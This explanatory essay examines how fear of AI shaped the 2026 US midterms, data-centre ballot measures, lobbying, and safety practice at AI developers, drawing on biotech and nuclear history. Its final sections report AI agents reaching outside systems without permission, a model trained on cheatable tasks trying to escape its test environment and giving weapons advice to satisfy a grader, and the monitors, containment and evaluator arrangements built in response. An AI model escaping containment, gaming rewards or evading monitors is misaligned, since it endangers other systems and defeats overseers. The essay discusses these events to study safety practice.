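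The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested whether concern about AI affects how people vote. Polls beforehand gave little sign that it would. According to the Cato Institute, fewer than 1% of voters in an October New York Times/Siena poll named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked the subject tenth of 11 issues, ahead only of climate change.

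Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that in NBC's exit poll, which surveyed people as they voted, 23% called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. This is compatible with the result above because a person can name only one most important issue but can call several issues crucial. A voter who put the cost of living first may also have been thinking about an electricity bill that data centres had raised.

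According to Cato, 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi also thought AI would do society more harm than good. NDTV Profit (2026) puts the national figure at two-thirds, which looks high compared with the state results.

Voters had the most direct effect where data centres were on the ballot. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures and found that voters backed restrictions in all but one. In a later count, reported in WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026), voters backed restrictions in 44 of 47 measures, with one defeat and two results outstanding. The defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data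 centers in the midterms*.

Ohio had 21 of the measures, and many passed easily. Perry approved restrictions with 87% of the vote and Sunbury approved a ban on large data centres with 79%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). A year before the vote, Piqua's city commissioners used an emergency procedure to approve a $1 billion data centre for Meta without the usual three readings. Voters there banned new data centres above 25 megawatts and removed three commissioners from office, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026).

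In these towns public concern clearly changed policy, because the voters wrote the rules themselves. Most changes to AI policy have to pass through a legislature, where organised interests have more chances to intervene. Opponents in these towns had also organised well enough to get a measure onto the ballot, so the near-unanimous results overstate how many people elsewhere in the country would vote the same way. Still, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities nationally, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre built in their community.

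The measures also have limits. WVXU expects projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned, and Piqua's officials said it was unclear whether the ban would affect Meta's data centre. In Urbana, which banned data centres above 7.5 megawatts, a developer had already sued over earlier restrictions. WYSO reports that the developer offered the city $50 million to let the project proceed, and that losing the lawsuit could cost it more than $100 million.

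### Which fear moved votes

Local harms seem to have mattered more than extinction in public opposition to data centres. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. The researchers' article, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), does not list extinction among the reasons.

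Electricity bills had already become a political issue by 2025, when Georgia's voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates utilities. The average household bill there had reached $175 a month after six increases in two years, according to AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). Fear of rogue agents can't explain that vote, because it came before AI agents broke into outside companies in the summer of 2026.

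Some people may have opposed data centres because these were the only part of the AI industry they could vote on. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings represented voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as their anger about energy prices. He has a professional interest in interpreting the vote as opposition to AI itself, but CBS News found some support for his view. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to them.

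A few candidates did mention extinction. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won re-election in Georgia, said on election night that technology magnates "build bunkers while warning" that AI could wipe out humanity. But even he presented the danger as a reason to resent the wealthy people building AI.

Months of warnings about rogue agents evidently did not stop voters from acting on present harms, which counts against the strongest form of the distraction claim. But the data-centre measures do little about biased software, fraud or loss of control. A town can block a data centre, but the company can build elsewhere and train the same model.

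### Whether AI decided the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and several had campaigned hard against data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win.

The August survey offers some evidence for this. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House of Representatives and 25% for a Republican. Opposition was still linked to planning to vote for a Democrat after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But opposition may not have caused the voting preference, because people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have adopted that candidate's view of data centres.

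Other issues probably mattered more than AI. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters' main concerns were the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. All of these could have hurt the party that held the White House, whatever voters thought about AI.

Some politicians changed course before an election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. After the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, officials shut down the automatic system responsible. Abbott still lost to a Democrat, who said Abbott had paused permits "in name only". As opposition grew, Abbott had given up a policy he once championed, which is better evidence of public influence than his defeat, since the defeat had many possible causes.

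### Forty-one of 48, and ten of 17

Two rival networks of super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, tried to influence who would write the next AI laws. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic backs Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

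According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported (85%) won, with two races still undecided four days after the election. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) won. By this measure, the opponents of regulation might seem to have done much better.

These rates mean little, because many candidates would have won without help. In an invented example, one network backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97% chance of winning, and eight in difficult races, each with a 25% chance. It can expect about 41 wins out of 48 even if its money changes nothing. Another network that backs five equally safe candidates and 12 with a 40% chance can expect about ten wins out of 17. Both networks' actual records could therefore have come about without either network affecting any race.

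Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A network that wants to influence legislation has good reason to do this, because it gains access to people who will almost certainly be in Congress. Its largest bet on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

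Public First suffered the more expensive defeat, spending about $15 million in a New York Democratic primary to support Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so his loss doesn't show that voters there rejected regulation.

Winning candidates may also disagree with the network that advertised for them. Leading the Future was a major supporter of Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who won a House seat and wants "federal guardrails". It also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for Florida governor and then supported state regulations that its donors opposed.

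To estimate the money's effect, researchers would have to compare candidates who received it with similar candidates from the same party who didn't. Stan cites Fortune's finding that in the closest races most Republicans backed by either network lost, which suggests a general swing against their party.

Public First helped elect two people who know how to write AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener, the author of California's law on catastrophic risk. Long-range worry may therefore reach Congress mainly through donors and a few committed legislators, even if it changes few votes.

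### The accord, and the weeks after the election

On 29 September, five weeks before the election, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and give a board committee a role in oversight. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary. Nobody can enforce it in court.

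A government might be expected to make an accord like this when voters worry about AI but rank it near the bottom of their concerns, since it lets the president show that he has acted and imposes no costs on the industry. But the accord also followed the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's public call for companies to slow down, and either could have prompted it without pressure from voters. Lundgren and Tallberg's results suggest that Americans would like the accord's emphasis on safety but would rather have the government in charge.

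Since the election, the White House has continued to support data centres. According to Talking Points Memo, Trump threatened within days of the vote to penalise American companies that build them abroad. Bernie Sanders instead responded to the local votes by calling for a national ban on new data centres.

The industry has been more conciliatory. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* reports that the trade group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge to be more open with communities and avoid straining their power and water supplies. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, another trade group, said that companies needed to earn trust before building anything, and that his members had doubts about Ohio's future appeal. The article also reports that Amy Acton, the state's governor-elect, has proposed a conditional moratorium.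 The group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures to put a ban on large data centres into the state constitution in 2027.

Ohio will be a good test of Downs's theory, because voters there are about to hear much more about what restrictions cost. The state's chamber of commerce says that data centres contributed $9.1 billion to the economy and supported 69,600 jobs in 2025. If Downs was right, some enthusiasm for restrictions should fade as voters hear such figures. The local bans could remain even if support fades, since several towns wrote them into their charters.

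The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so it has had no chance to respond. Democrats will control its agenda and can hold hearings on AI, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Opponents of regulation therefore need far fewer votes than supporters do. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that no AI regulation could pass without those 60 Senate votes.

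## Does fear lead to safer design?

Fear of AI makes systems safer only if it leads people to find a remedy and then use it. Even if Congress had the votes to regulate AI, it could only require engineers to do what somebody already knows how to do. Psychologists have studied how individuals respond to frightening messages, and the histories of genetic engineering and nuclear power show how scientists, companies and regulators responded when people came to fear a whole technology.

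### What a frightening message does

A fear appeal is a message meant to change people's behaviour by showing them a danger, such as a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and six co-authors combined the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, which covered 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, people who received a frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than comparison groups on measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average recipient above about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

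The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do about the danger. It averaged 0.43 standard deviations with such advice and 0.21 without, which correspond to about 67% and 58%. These averages come from different studies, so the messages with advice may have differed in other ways too.

The difference fits the extended parallel process model, a well-known theory summarised in *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*. According to the theory, people who see a threat try to control either the danger or their own fear. Those who think they can avert the danger will follow the advice, while those who feel helpless may reject the message to feel better.

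Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the main American public health agency favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Tannenbaum and her co-authors found no conditions in which the appeals generally backfired, but they have backfired in individual experiments. In one, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children strengthened people's belief in the myth that vaccines cause autism.

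Fear also seems to change what people say more easily than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal were as likely to get the vaccine as people who saw one without.

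All this research concerns individuals deciding about their own lives. A smoker can act on fear by quitting, but hardly anyone who fears AI can redesign a model. The findings suggest that warnings about AI should at least tell people what they can do. Even then, people may choose an action that makes no system safer, such as voting against a local data centre. Engineers and executives can act more directly, but they work under budgets and deadlines that experiments with flipcharts don't reproduce.

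### A bacterium designed to die outside the laboratory

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating molecules called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. Other scientists objected that the altered bacteria might infect people, and he postponed the experiment.

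*A Controversy On Tape* lists questions that nobody could then answer with confidence. Could such organisms endanger public health? Was it ethical to move genes between species? Would the technique lead to the genetic engineering of people?

In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already carry. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that can move between bacteria. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic method of cloning genes in plasmids, also signed, so the people best able to do the experiments were among those who agreed to stop.

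The biologist Philippe Kourilsky, quoted in *Trust in Science*, raised a problem with the moratorium: how could anyone find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some and taking a little risk? In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to work out an answer.

*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles the scientists adopted: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Scientists could then resume most work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but they put off the most dangerous ones. The organisers kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. This made agreement easier, because no laboratory precaution could settle whether people should alter their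 descendants.

Some of the containment was biological. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, spent about a year building a strain of *E. coli* that would die if it escaped. The strain could not make a chemical it needed for its cell wall, so it burst if it grew without a supply from the laboratory. Early versions survived by coating themselves in slime, so Curtiss had to remove that ability too. He named the finished strain chi-1776, after the year of American independence.

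The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, required that no more than one cell in 100 million of such a strain be able to preserve the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. A millilitre of dense culture can contain a billion bacteria, so spilling that amount might leave about ten survivors even if the strain met the standard. For riskier experiments, the NIH therefore required special laboratories as well. Like Kletz's inherently safer design, Curtiss's strain reduced the hazard itself, so that safety depended less on the care of laboratory staff.

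The NIH published its rules in June 1976, and they applied to institutions that received its grants but not to private companies. Harvard was then planning a laboratory for moderately hazardous experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings about it. In July the city council asked for a three-month pause on the riskier research, and later extended the moratorium. It also appointed a review board made up mostly of residents with no background in the subject, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer.

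After months of hearings, the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards. The council made this law in February 1977, for companies as well as universities. The fear did not drive the research away for long. Biogen moved to Cambridge in the early 1980s, and many other biotechnology companies followed.

Fear led to safer design in this case because biologists narrowed it to one hazard, the escape of a living organism. They could contain that hazard, and the NIH could withhold grants from institutions that refused to try. It remained unknown whether the hazard was real. The altered bacteria never caused an epidemic, and the NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s as scientists became less worried. There would also have been no epidemic if the experiments had been harmless all along, so its absence doesn't show that Curtiss's strain prevented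 a disaster.

### Three Mile Island and the reactors nobody ordered

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. Their instruments also made it seem that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the reactor's core melted, but the building contained nearly all the radioactive material.

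Investigators identified exactly what had gone wrong. They also found that the same type of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators had at first made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned colleagues that it could happen again, but nobody had told the operators at Three Mile Island.

Many of the remedies followed directly from these findings. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to install an indicator of the valve's actual position, train operators better and prepare for emergencies. In December 1979, on the advice of a presidential commission, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its staff inspect and rate every plant and circulate reports of faults so that operators at one plant learn from a near miss at another.

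The political scientist Joseph Rees explained the companies' motive in the title of his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. The companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could force all of them to close, so the public's fear gave each one a strong interest in how its competitors behaved.

INPO had no legal power, and peer pressure sometimes failed. Rees describes how INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left the following year. The industry's own inspectors had more influence once a regulator had shown it would close a plant.

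Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the NRC's new rules and the industry's growing experience. The system also missed damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

Orders for nuclear plants in the United States collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although fear after the accident is often blamed for ending their construction. American companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but only four in 1975, three in 1976, four in 1977 and two in 1978. After the oil crisis of 1973, electricity use grew more slowly than the companies had expected, while interest rates and building costs rose. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered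 after 1973.

The Three Mile Island accident may still have prevented a recovery, and it made the unfinished plants more expensive. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was the worst affected. After the accident, a new plant needed a workable emergency plan, and in 1983 the local county declared that it could not evacuate people safely along the island's crowded roads. The owner finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion but never sold electricity from it.

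Public fear improved operating plants, where people had found specific faults, such as a misleading indicator light, and a regulator could demand repairs. The same fear could not improve the design at Shoreham, because the county's objection was about the limited roads off Long Island, which engineers could not fix by changing the reactor.

### Companies founded out of worry

Worry about unsafe AI has also led people to start companies that build it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, considered AI a grave risk to humanity. Elon Musk invested in DeepMind and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on the technology. Google bought the company in 2014. The next year, Sam Altman emailed Musk that it was probably impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December, the two helped found OpenAI. The email became public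 years later, when Musk sued OpenAI.

Several OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, then left because they wanted a company more focused on safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk started xAI in 2023 and also presented it as a safer alternative. Each time, founders who distrusted the existing developers added another competitor.

Critics object that more competitors mean less time for precautions. OpenAI recognised this danger in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. But in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

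The founders reply that rivals would build advanced AI anyway, and that a careful company can do safety research on the most capable models, which outsiders can't easily study. Amodei's claim that competitors copy good practices has some support, since Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators and OpenAI later made the same promise.

Events in 2022 and early 2023 support the critics. Google had built a capable chatbot but was reluctant to release it. Within weeks of ChatGPT's success, Google's managers were treating it as an emergency, and they released a rival in March 2023. ChatGPT also depended on training with human feedback, a method that Christiano and other safety researchers had helped to develop. The method made the chatbot more useful and less likely to produce offensive text, and therefore more competitive.

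Judging the founders fairly would require knowing what Google would have done without them. It might have reached the same point a few years later, with more time for safety research, or it might have faced less pressure to do that research at all.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want common standards so that companies taking more precautions do not fall behind. They said that OpenAI had paused training despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Nuclear operators had the same problem before the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was created, although they did not have to fear losing customers to a rival with a better reactor.

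### What developers changed in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing repeatedly reached external computer systems they had no permission to use. Both companies then stopped some of their work and changed how they did the rest.

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

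OpenAI also isolated models more strictly and extended its monitoring. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, which is a substantial expense that a rival could avoid by skipping the monitoring.

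A further incident in September led to another pause, which lasted 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since concluded that developers should train their most advanced models without a live internet connection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company continually has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its containment.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had relied too heavily on a single layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment. Anthropic built software that blocks an action if a model seems to be trying to escape, then ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment was sealed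 and to give the model explicit limits.

Anthropic's largest reassignment of staff came before the July incidents. In early April it began a company-wide security effort and moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Researchers moved too, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

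Anthropic had acted because its new model, Mythos, was an attractive target for thieves and its own use of agents was growing quickly. This is evidence that developers can act on a danger they foresee. But the effort overlooked tests run by outside organisations, where the incidents reported in July took place. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, so that disclosure helped Anthropic find its own mistakes.

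The most informative result concerns one cause of the misbehaviour, reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Later it deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. It behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

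This suggests that engineers can reduce the danger by repairing the tasks, much as an accurate indicator light would have helped at Three Mile Island. But the experiment used a far higher proportion of faulty tasks than ordinary training does, and another AI model simulated the systems under attack. Anthropic does not think that cheating in training explains all of the misbehaviour. In a later account, it admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe problems, and called the subject "unsettled science" (Anthropic).

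In November the company went further and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no particular incident caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

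The delay is small compared with the speed of development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the previous year's rate. The delay could still be valuable if the engineers used it to fix an important fault.

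### Who has to be convinced

OpenAI also wants developers to argue for the safety of a training run before continuing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. In a safety case for an AI agent, developers might claim that the agent can't reach the internet, and cite the network's design and the results of attempted escapes as evidence.

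OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant and new abilities can bring new complications.

The early guidelines address several weaknesses that the incidents exposed. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove opportunities for reward hacking, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply when the company or its customers use a finished model.

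Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which would give them a personal reason to take it seriously. But all of these managers would still work for the company that wants the model.

Britain's offshore oil industry has a more independent system of safety review. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case. Under the law that followed, a platform could operate only if a government regulator with no stake in the oil had accepted its case.

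A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. An official review found that they had treated it largely as paperwork, because everyone assumed the aircraft was safe given its long record. An AI developer under pressure to release a model might make the same mistake.

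In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that could challenge its reasoning, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's part involves six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

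Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand changes just because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators, but argues that the arrangement provides less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

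None of these evaluators has the legal power to stop a training run. OpenAI itself has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Until Congress passes some, the pressure on AI developers comes mostly from their own managers, the public, their customers and a few state laws. American biologists in 1976, by contrast, had to satisfy the agency that paid for their research.

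### Whether one measure can serve both kinds of risk

Even fear that leads to safer design may leave somebody worse off if people must choose between reducing present harms and reducing long-range risks. Some design measures can do both. For example, outside testers with access to a model before its release can check whether it treats job applicants unfairly and whether it escapes when given a difficult task.

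Suppose that arranging secure access to a model costs 60 units, and that tests for bias and tests for loss of control cost 20 each. Two organisations that each ran one set of tests would spend 80 units each, or 160 in total. One organisation that ran both sets would spend 100. The saving comes from sharing the access, since the tests have little in common.

That saving benefits people who face present harms only if somebody includes tests for those harms. Britain's AI Security Institute has the access and expertise to test advanced models, but its current remit excludes bias. Anthropic says that testing by the British institute and its American counterpart has materially improved the security of Anthropic's systems. This is useful evidence about safeguards against misuse, but not about fairness.

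Developers could also test one another's models. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating an agreement to do so, according to Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026). It would cover only models already on sale. A competitor has good reason to look hard for faults, but may be less interested in harms that its own product also causes.

Testing before release misses some dangers of each kind. A hiring tool may discriminate only when a particular employer uses it on a particular group of applicants, which someone testing the underlying model can't foresee. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes a related case for releasing systems gradually and learning from real-world use. For agents that can break into other computers, testing before release may come too late, because the incidents of 2026 happened while companies were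 still training or evaluating the models. Some happened during outside testing, so outside testers need containment as good as the developer's.

Other measures address only one kind of risk. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that examine a conversation and block it if the model seems to be helping someone make a biological weapon. They might prevent a catastrophe, but they don't help someone whose loan application was wrongly rejected by a bank's software. An audit of that software would help the applicant but wouldn't reduce the danger of a biological weapon.

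Companies' safety rules can favour such single-purpose measures. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI gives priority to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biased hiring is plausible and measurable, but it is an old problem and usually builds up over many decisions. OpenAI can address bias under other policies, but the framework's strictest requirements apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

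Someone also needs to check that a safeguard against catastrophe is running. Anthropic first released models with its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on chats with the company's contractors until April 2026. An outsider who tested only the public version could not have discovered the gap.
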